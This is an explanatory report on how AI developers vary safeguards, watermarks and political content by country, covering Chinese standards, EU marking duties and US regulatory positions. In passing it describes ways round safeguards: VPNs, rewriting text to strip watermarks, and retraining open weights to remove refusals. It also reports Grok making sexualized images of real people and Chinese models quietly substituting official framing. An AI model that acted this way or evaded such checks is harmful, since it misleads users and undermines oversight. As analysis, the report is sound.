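If a developer leaves virology papers out of a model's training data, users cannot extract the missing knowledge with clever wording, although they can still paste in a paper. To offer a version with that knowledge in another country, the developer can continue training the same model on the omitted papers instead of starting again. Removing knowledge from a finished model is much less reliable, so a developer that wants two versions would do better to build the stricter one first.

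Safety training costs far less than the original training. The developer can even leave the model's parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which its servers load only for users in one region. Testing may cost more than the safety training, because the developer has to search each version for ways around its refusals and repeat the search after every update.

Running two full sets of parameters is also expensive because the chips that hold the European model cannot serve American traffic when European demand falls at night. In a hypothetical example, Europe needs 40 groups of chips at its busiest hour and the rest of the world needs 100, but their combined need never exceeds 115 because they are busy at different times. One shared model needs 115 groups, while two separate models need 140, about 22% more. An adapter avoids much of this waste because all users still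 share the main model.

System instructions are a much cheaper way to vary safeguards by region. A developer can add hidden text to every conversation with a user in France, for example telling the model not to recommend a candidate in French elections. The model usually follows these instructions, but a persistent user can sometimes get it to ignore them. Businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, so the developer cannot rely on this method for those products.

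Filters are harder to bypass with persuasive prompts because they are separate programs from the model, but they take computing power. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of its filters against chemical and biological weapons increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%. Once a filter is running, the developer can make it stricter in one country at almost no extra cost.

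Account checks let developers vary safeguards by user as well as by region. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, adds protections. European rules can delay safeguards as well as features. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the EU would get the age check some weeks later because of "regional requirements."

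All these regional versions depend on knowing where the user is. Even if a developer trained a separate, stricter model for France, someone in Paris could still use a VPN to reach the American one. Safeguards trained into a model are harder to trick than filters, but users can avoid either just as easily by faking their location. Only better location checks, such as asking for a local payment card or phone number, make that harder.

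### How Anthropic's watermark works

Several developers have had to apply the EU's marking duty to text, and most of the large ones signed the accompanying code of practice. According to the European Commission, independent experts drafted the code, and 266 organizations had signed by 18 November 2026. Developers can choose whether to sign, but they must meet the duty either way. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that following the code creates a presumption of compliance, and that a company may comply in another way. Slaughter and May is more cautious because, under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

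Anthropic signed in July 2026 and announced its text watermark in August. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the method with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text follows the pattern more often than expected by chance.

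Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a simplified form of that method, the key gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The system draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time both draws produce the same word, which has a ½ chance of scoring 1. The rest of the time the draws differ, and there is a ¾ chance that at least one of the two words scores 1. The chance that the chosen word scores 1 is therefore:

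*½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 62.5%*

In text written without the key, each choice has a 50% chance of being a one. Over 200 choices, marked text should contain about 125 ones and unmarked text about 100, and unmarked text would reach 125 less than once in 3,000 attempts. The method works poorly on short passages because, over 20 choices, marked text should contain 12 or 13 ones instead of 10, and unmarked text reaches 13 about 13% of the time.

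The scores favor neither word in the long run, so readers should not notice the mark. Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind test on live Gemini traffic, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The method leaves no mark where only one word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia," both draws will be "Mathematica," so the key cannot affect the choice. Computer code carries less of the mark for the same reason.

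Editing quickly weakens the pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a similar system. With a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. The EU exempts texts of 200 tokens or fewer, so the detector would miss about one in five unedited passages at the shortest length the duty covers. Users can also avoid the watermark by rewriting the text, without using a VPN.

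### Why Anthropic marks text worldwide

Anthropic says it applies the mark everywhere at launch because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region," and that it is still evaluating approaches. That wording leaves open whether the obstacle is technical or legal.

The mark's key affects only how the system draws words, so the same model parameters can produce marked or unmarked text. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes in a footnote that on some older models the mark may fail if a customer changes the settings that control how words are drawn. Anthropic describes the mark as applied "at the model level," but it means that the mark appears in every product that uses the model. Slaughter and May offer the cost of computing power as a possible reason, which would be a strong explanation if the mark were in the parameters.

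The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka made the same objection when the plan became public, asking why Anthropic could not apply the method only to EU users. A reader replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up when the model generates it. This is a better explanation than computing power. The Act can cover a system whose output is used in the EU, and a Brazilian company that builds a product on Claude may have customers in Portugal. If Anthropic marked text only for accounts in Europe, the text those customers receive would be unmarked.

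The law still doesn't clearly require a worldwide mark. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* treats its worldwide use as Anthropic's choice, probably made to avoid maintaining two versions of the code. Anthropic may have acted out of legal caution, convenience, or both.

Anthropic also goes further than the Act requires within Europe. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that the watermark can appear in text that Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that a light edit usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. Translation is a clearer case, because the Commission's guidelines treat it as exempt but Anthropic marks it on the grounds that Claude chooses every word.

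Anthropic has extended the mark since August, and by early December 2026 it covered older models, going back to Claude Opus 3, and text from Claude models sold through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The mark still applied worldwide, but access to the detector follows the EU code. Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, media organizations and researchers. Among civil society groups, it lists only those in the EU, so a charity in Kenya may receive marked text without being able to check it.

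### What OpenAI, Google and Meta did

OpenAI made the opposite choice two months later. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 October, sets out a phased introduction of text watermarks. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a regional start leaves "room to learn from real-world use and feedback." *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that EU users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would get watermarked text on every plan over the following weeks, and that business customers using OpenAI's API could turn the watermark on anywhere in the world. OpenAI has not said whether it will make the watermark a global default.

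This arrangement also covers the Brazilian company with customers in Portugal, by letting that company decide. It is unclear whether regulators will accept this, but it shows that a large developer can turn a text watermark on for some users and off for others. Any technical obstacle for Anthropic is probably in its own systems.

OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) states that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API carry both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, and it mentions no regional limit. OpenAI began adding metadata to images in 2024, before the EU duty applied. California law now gives it another reason to continue. Barnes & Thornburg explain that the state's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week as the EU duty, covers images, video and audio but not text. The Act applies to publicly accessible systems with more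 than a million monthly users, wherever those users are.

Only the European rule requires text marks, and they are unpopular. A company that applies them worldwide risks annoying customers outside Europe, while a second version without them costs almost nothing. By Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison of costs, even a small loss of customers would then be a reason to use the marks only in Europe.

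Google was marking text before the EU required it. According to Information Age, an Australian publication, Google already used SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video in August 2026. Its practice therefore does not demonstrate a Brussels effect, although the EU rule may make it harder for Google to stop. Google has gone further than OpenAI in letting people check for marks. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported the worldwide release of a detector for images and video in October. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, partly because of the risk of false positives.

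Meta signed the part of the code for generative AI providers, but this does not establish whether it marks text outside the EU. xAI was not on the Commission's list of signatories in November, but the marking duty still applies to it.

Even if every developer applied its mark worldwide, the marks would not form a single system. A study published by the European Commission (2026) judged text-marking methods against five criteria, including whether one detector could recognize every company's marks. Anthropic's key cannot do this because it detects only text from Claude.

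### Grok's image editing

In January 2026, xAI applied one setting worldwide and another only regionally to very similar content. In the preceding weeks, users of X, xAI's social network, had been asking the company's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations.

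In its response on 14 January, X announced that the Grok account on X would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, everywhere in the world. Only paying subscribers could still create or edit images through that account. X also blocked Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. In a country with no such law, a subscriber could no longer upload a colleague's photograph and have Grok put her in a bikini, but could still ask for a new picture of a real person in one.

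Political pressure is a more likely reason for the difference than technology, because X could have geoblocked the editing too. Several governments were investigating at once, including the one in X's home market, and a picture posted on X from one country is visible in most others. The worldwide limit was narrower than it sounded. Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app and website still produced sexualized images of real people, which suggests that X had restricted one way of reaching the model and left the model itself mostly unchanged.

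### Features withheld from the EU

Developers have often released AI features later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts. It launched a version with fewer features in March 2025. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing competition rules that require it to open its systems to rivals.

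These delays concerned privacy and competition law, not the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. All of them ended within a year. In these cases, geoblocking gave the companies time to negotiate or adapt and did not create a lasting European version of the technology.

Apple has also shown that a company can check more than a user's internet address to determine location. When it introduced live translation through its AirPods earphones in September 2025, it blocked the feature for people who were in the EU and whose Apple accounts were registered there. An American visiting Paris could use it, but a Parisian could not get it just by turning on a VPN. Apple lifted the restriction that December.

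### Llama's licence

Meta also tried to keep Europeans from using some of the models it gives away. In July 2024 it said European regulation was too unpredictable for it to release its upcoming multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, in the EU. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the terms did not license the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. They could still use the text-only models. Meta repeated the exclusion in 2025 for Llama 4, where it covered every model because they all accept images.

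The terms made an exception for people who only use a finished product. An American company could build an app on the multimodal version of Llama 3.2 and offer it in Paris, but a Paris startup had no right to build the same app. The exclusion therefore mainly reduced Meta's dealings with European developers and did little to protect Europeans from anything the model might do.

### Why open weights defeat regional settings

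Llama's licence could not keep the model files out of Europe. Anyone who downloaded them in Canada could send them to a friend in Spain, who could run them on a private computer without Meta's knowledge.

A developer might try to satisfy a strict government by publishing a cautious model in that country and a more permissive one elsewhere. Users in the strict country can still download the permissive model or train away the cautious model's refusals, which costs far less than building a new model.

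A strict country's rules can also affect users in more permissive countries. When a developer trains a model to satisfy one government, everyone who downloads it gets the same behavior, such as the political refusals in many Chinese models.

Watermarks of the kind Anthropic uses are especially easy to remove from an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave out the step that uses the watermark's key. Researchers have trained models to imitate a watermark without that step, but further training can weaken the imitation.

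Safeguards can still differ by region when a company other than the developer hosts the model. A cloud provider in Germany can run an open-weight model behind its own filters and refuse customers it cannot identify. Its users are then subject to German rules, but the provider chooses the settings, and users who dislike them can switch to another host.

### Which rules spread for technical reasons

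Rules on training data are among the hardest to confine to one region. If European copyright law leads a developer to leave a publisher's books out of its training data, American users also get a model trained without those books. Slaughter and May, a law firm, lists this extension of copyright law beyond the EU among the controversies over the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A developer could train the American version further on the missing books, but it would have to test and run a second model, which few would do for a small gain.

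Testing rules have effects outside the region that sets them, because a danger that a company finds while testing for European regulators is just as real elsewhere. The company could still respond differently by region, for example by adding a filter only in Europe, but it would then have to explain to Americans why it left a known danger in place for them.

A rule based on where output ends up can also push a developer toward one worldwide setting, because text and pictures cross borders after they leave the system. This effect is weaker because the developer can accept some legal risk or shift it to business customers, as OpenAI did with text. Developers have no such technical reason to apply rules on visible labels, age limits, system instructions and filters worldwide. When they do, the reason is more likely to be their reputation, their customers or pressure at home.

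Rules on protecting a model's parameters from theft are the clearest case for a single standard. A thief needs only one copy, so guarding the European servers better than the American ones would not make European users any safer.

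## Conflicting content rules in China, Europe and the United States

Governments broadly agree that developers should protect a model's parameters from theft, but they disagree about what a model should tell people about politics. A chatbot that treats Taiwan as a separate country can fail a Chinese safety test, and one that denies the Holocaust can break French law. In the United States, a developer can lose federal customers if officials consider its chatbot ideologically slanted. Adopting the strictest rule everywhere would not satisfy all of these governments.

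### What China requires of a public chatbot

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values." They ban content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the provider of a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

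Regulators keep checking models after that. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which officials focused on how models handled politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan tightened its rules for collecting web data, and other companies improved their filters against political and pornographic material.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the limits on bad answers that the Measures leave unspecified. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting registration and testing, so a provider that ignores it takes a risk. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it.

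The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. These are the main tests:

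| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
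| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at most 5% |

A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail the last test, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs." So the developer needs a model that answers many political questions acceptably.

The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can do badly on some of them and still pass. A provider has to write at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks in the first group, or 400 in a bank of 2,000. If the test sample had the same proportions, 200 of its 1,000 questions would come from that group. A model could fail half of those and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test and the regulators' audits make this harder in practice. CSET thinks it is unclear how far China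 can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

The standard's definition of "model-generated content" is the most important detail for users abroad. The 90% test applies to this content, defined as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. A provider also needs filters, including a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week, but it cannot pass the test with filters alone because the model's own answers have to be acceptable. If the developer achieves this through safety training, foreign users of the model get the same answers.

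### What Chinese models tell foreign users

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

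Most foreign users do not write in Chinese, so the English results matter more for them. Models refused somewhat less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The two groups behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap.

Pan and Xu caution that they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the Measures took effect, refused least, as one would expect if the rules increased refusals. But it also has academic origins, which might explain the difference. Most of the models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o represent 2025.

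A foreign user can reach a Chinese model through the developer's app or programming interface (API), or through a copy that someone else runs. If the censorship were only in the app, the other two routes would avoid it.

DeepSeek applies some of its content restrictions in the app. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, users watched it begin to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and then delete the answer, as a separate output filter would. But the app does not seem to account for most of the restrictions users see. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared DeepSeek's website with its API and found that the API seemed to reproduce the website's answers. The comparison was informal, so it could have missed differences on the most sensitive topics.

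DeepSeek's R1 model rarely blocks politically sensitive topics outright when used through the API. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers submitted 646 such topics and got an error or an empty response for only 12, or about 2%. More often, R1 gave an answer that left out critical material or replaced it with the government's framing. The gap between R1's visible reasoning and its final answer was widest on topics that involved the Chinese government or calls to mobilize.

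The downloadable parameters also carry censorship, though the amount varies by developer. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship built into R1 itself, compares R1 with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Of 10,030 prompts on censored subjects, QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same law, so the law does not set a single level of refusal. However, this count would miss answers that repeated the official line without refusing.

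More recent models show the pattern outside their developers' own services. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting various claims, using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. As a control, they compared factually grounded claims critical of China with similar harmless ones. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts for the critical claims than for the harmless ones.

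Counting refusals may increasingly understate the effect. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese models that interpret both images and text mostly replaced the sensitive part with other content. A search for phrases like "I cannot answer" would not detect this. The national standard limits refusals, so a developer training a model to pass it would have a reason to prefer substitution. But developers everywhere have tried to make their models refuse less, so the standard may not be the main cause.

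Chinese content rules therefore reach many foreign users, although the Measures cover only services for the mainland public. The law does not require DeepSeek to give a user in Brazil the official account of Taiwan. DeepSeek does so because it trains one model for everyone, the same choice that spreads European rules in Bradford's theory. GLM 5.2 and QwQ-32B suggest that a Chinese developer can choose differently. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, but this did not change the answers in DeepSeek's own app.

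Chinese state influence also reaches models that Chinese law does not cover. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state-controlled media shape models through their training text. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. An American developer's model can pick up this slant without any law requiring it, and the developer would have to make an effort to correct it.

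Western models also avoid some political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how often models refuse to discuss political figures. Claude and GPT refused more often when prompted in Chinese, and Google's Gemini app refused more than most models in every language because of its safety filters. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. Some apparent refusals only meant the model did not recognize the person.

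Bias is harder to measure when governments dispute the right answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with ten questions on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English, while MiniMax M2 scored five in Chinese and six in English. These scores show how closely each model's answers follow Beijing's position. They are weaker evidence of factual accuracy than Pan and Xu's results, because Taiwan's legal status is disputed, while Liu Xiaobo's nationality is not.

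### What the United States objects to

President Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," sets two principles for language models. The models should be "truth-seeking," which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders.

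A vendor that breaks the contract terms may have to pay the cost of taking its model out of service, but private customers gain no right to a neutral chatbot. A developer may build in a partisan judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it. It can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model. It could also sell agencies a separately adjusted model without changing its global default.

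On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to 13 technology companies about foreign rules that affect ordinary consumers. The recipients included Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to Britain's Online Safety Act, and to British demands for access to encrypted data.

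His main worry was that the incentive to simplify compliance by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions" would lead companies to censor Americans, or weaken the security of Americans' data, even where foreign law did not technically require it.

Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises encrypted messages and then weakens the encryption for a foreign government, it may deceive its customers. He argued that a company may also deceive Americans if it censors them to appease a foreign power without telling them, because they do not expect it to do so. He added that applying a foreign country's rules to people outside that country "might be an unfair practice."

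If the FTC enforced this view, a company would risk a penalty for keeping one strict version worldwide, which is the penalty term in the earlier comparison of costs. The risk would also depend on why the company adopted a policy. A developer whose chatbot refuses to deny the Holocaust would face no trouble under this theory if it chose that policy itself, but could if it adopted the policy for Americans because of French law. Anthropic's worldwide watermark, which follows an EU rule, probably falls outside the theory because it removes no content and the company announced it publicly.

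The letter was a warning from one official, not a decision by the Commission or a court, and he mostly wrote that conduct "may" or "might" break the law. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the claims about broken encryption promises conventional but the idea that censorship can be unfair novel. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that consumers suffered a legally recognized harm they could not avoid. That is difficult for speech on a private platform, because the First Amendment restrains the American government, not companies or foreign states.

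Companies may still change their policies to avoid an investigation. Zweifel-Keegan says they could either keep foreign restrictions out of the American service or tell American users prominently that the restrictions apply. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, a memo by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, recommends caution before adopting any uniform worldwide content policy and notes that some foreign laws may forbid telling users about the restrictions.

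The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any company for applying foreign content rules to Americans by early December 2026. The closest it came was to consider suing YouTube for removing users' videos, as MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) reported in August. Nothing suggests that YouTube removed the videos because of foreign law.

The FTC has extended its argument to AI. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems toward ideological aims without telling users. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) traces the proposal to the president's order of December 2025, which directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to accurate answers. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement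 Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), obeying a state law such as Colorado's does not excuse deception, but a company may avoid deceiving users by being truthful about what its model is meant to do. The statement apparently remains a draft.

Critics objected to the FTC's proposal for opposite reasons. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the proposal omits a larger danger. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the FTC to make AI companies tell users when an answer relies on media controlled by an adversarial state.

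Ferguson's 2025 letter named only European and British laws, but his reasoning would also apply to Chinese models. An American company might build a customer service product on a Chinese open-weight model without telling customers that the model omits facts Beijing dislikes. Those customers would then unknowingly get answers shaped by a foreign government's demands. That is closer to the deception Ferguson described than most of what European law requires.

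### Europe's reply

The European Commission says the Digital Services Act applies to services offered to people in the EU and does not govern speech abroad. The Act requires platforms to deal with content that is illegal under other EU laws or under the national laws of member states, which differ. It does not contain its own list of forbidden opinions. In November 2025, for instance, Grok claimed in a French-language post on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, though not in the United States, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

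The text of the Act supports the Commission. It limits the territorial scope of an authority's order that a platform remove illegal content to what the order's objective strictly requires. Ferguson complained that companies might do more than foreign law demands, which does not really contradict this.

The disagreement is about the incentives the Act creates. His letter quotes a report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, who argue that the Act encourages companies to censor speech outside Europe as well. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, and breaches can cost them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform that changes its community rules to comply may find it easiest to change them for all users. Whether it does so depends on the company, as it did with privacy policies.

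European law as a whole also reaches further than the Commission's reply suggests. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a Facebook post that insulted an Austrian politician. It held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The case arose under older legislation. A platform that received such an order could not comply by blocking the post only in Austria.

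The Act affects AI developers mainly when a chatbot is part of a platform or search engine, as Grok is on X. European content rules of this kind rarely contradict American law outright, because a company can geoblock the illegal material, and neither the Commission nor Ferguson objects to that.

### How Western companies adapt

Apple followed this regional approach when Britain ordered it to provide access to encrypted cloud data. In February 2025 it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers rather than weaken it for everyone. That August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Weeks later the press reported a new British order limited to British users' data, so American pressure had apparently narrowed the demand without ending it.

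In China, Apple has had to use other companies' models for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) attributes this to China's restrictions on foreign AI technology, which led Apple to work with Alibaba and Baidu. Apple Intelligence became available elsewhere in 2024. China's cyberspace regulator registered it for public use only in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026). A second ministry later approved the use of Alibaba's models on iPhones. The features had still not reached mainland users in October 2026, according to Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026).

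China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) reported that Apple planned to launch its AI features in China in December. The Chinese version includes basic features such as photo editing but lacks the new AI version of Siri and the Image Playground picture generator, and its tools for generating text are limited. The missing features are mostly those that produce open-ended answers or images, which are the hardest to keep within China's content rules. Apple has not said that this is why it left them out, and some may depend on models it cannot use in China.

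China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 has special rules for models that run on a user's own device, as some of Apple's do. The device must check generated content with tools such as a keyword list, keep safety logs that it can upload or export, and update the list when it goes online. If Apple follows the standard, iPhones in China will have a safety system that iPhones in the United States do not.

Apple's global default stays the same, and Alibaba and the Chinese regulators gain much of the control over what the Chinese version will answer. Few AI developers could copy this arrangement. Apple could sell phones in China with or without AI, while OpenAI would have to offer ChatGPT itself. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and OpenAI does not offer it there.

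OpenAI adapts ChatGPT for other governments. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers versions of ChatGPT suited to local languages and culture, as well as help with data centers. Estonia became an early test when it introduced ChatGPT in its secondary schools. In early 2026, OpenAI said local versions could differ in language and tone but not in the substance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it is supposed to indicate to the user what kind of information is missing and why.

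That policy is nearly the opposite of the substitution researchers found in Chinese models. Without a notice, a user who gets a smooth official account has no reason to look elsewhere. Estonia, a democracy that asked for help with schooling, has not yet put the policy to a hard test. A government that bans criticism of its ruler might also object to the notice.

The American government also has its own versions. ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, lets agencies run OpenAI's models in their own cloud systems. That June, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for national security agencies and trained it to refuse less often when it handles classified material. Anthropic varied this safeguard by customer rather than by country because a refusal that protects the public from misuse can get in the way of an intelligence analyst.

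A company that filters content for China also has to keep those filters from affecting users elsewhere. In June 2021, on the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, Microsoft's search engine Bing, which is censored in China, showed no pictures in searches for "tank man" in the United States and other countries. Microsoft blamed human error and restored the results.

### When political content counts as safety

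Chinese and Western developers both say that they test their models for safety, but their tests overlap only in part. The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears throughout GB/T 45654-2025, means both "safety" and "security." The standard's English title uses "security," while CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks. Under either translation, the standard classes endorsing Taiwanese independence and revealing someone's medical records as the same kind of defect in a model.

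Suppose a Chinese test has 1,000 questions, 120 of which depend on the government's political line. One model answers those 120 frankly and makes no other mistakes, so it scores 88% and fails. Another model follows the official line but gives 90 answers that invade privacy, discriminate or promote violence. It scores 91% and passes. An English-speaking buyer who saw only the scores would pick the second model, although it is worse on everything that both China and the buyer's own country regard as harmful.

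The research benchmark ChineseSafe, a collection of 205,000 Chinese-language test items, includes political content as a safety category. A developer that trained its model to do well on ChineseSafe could adopt China's political rules without intending to.

Western tests can also reward models for refusing requests. Quelle and colleagues' benchmark tests whether models will help spread propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. Integrity scores, the share of responses in which a model neither repeated nor strengthened a claim, ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But many high-scoring models avoided political writing in general. A model could also score well by refusing anything awkward for Beijing, so the researchers added the control with factual criticism of China to distinguish censorship from resistance to propaganda.

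American and Chinese officials also disagree about discrimination. GB/T 45654-2025 lists discrimination by sex, age, ethnicity, belief and health among its risks and requires providers to write at least 50 test questions for each. The Trump administration considers some attempts to correct bias to be biased themselves, and the FTC has suggested that a company may deceive its customers if it makes such corrections without disclosing them. A model trained to avoid stereotypes could therefore score better on a Chinese safety test and draw an objection from an American agency.

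The two countries' tests agree more on pornography, privacy and the promotion of terrorism, so a developer could reuse its work on these topics in both. It would have to report results by category, because a single safety score mixes them with political topics.

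## Export controls and security rules that close markets

If a government objects to what a chatbot tells its users, the developer can change the chatbot or offer a local version. Developers usually cannot satisfy export controls this way, because the controls limit whom a company may serve or buy from. An American official deciding whether a Chinese laboratory may have a chip does not consider how well the laboratory filters its model's answers. China can also restrict the same sale. If the United States forbids the chip designer Nvidia to sell to Alibaba and China tells Alibaba not to buy from Nvidia, Nvidia cannot satisfy both governments by changing the chip.

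A company can't get around a rule based on who owns the customer by redesigning its product, but redesign did let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China for a time. The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, set limits on performance, so Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of one type, the H800. In October 2023, the United States tightened the limits to include the H800.

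### How American chip rules reach foreign companies

An AI chip may be designed in California, made in Taiwan and end up in Malaysia, and American law can apply at every step. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls many goods made abroad with American technology or software, so a Malaysian owner may need an American license to resell the chip. Even a company with no American offices has reason to obey, because it will want more chips later. Farrell and Newman describe this kind of chokepoint.

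| Date | American rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Restricts sales of the fastest chips to China |
| November 2023 | Headquarters rule | Restricts sales in any country to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Would have required licenses worldwide for chips and for some models' parameters |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Lets Nvidia apply to sell a faster chip, the H200, to China under conditions |
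| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Restricts chips for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

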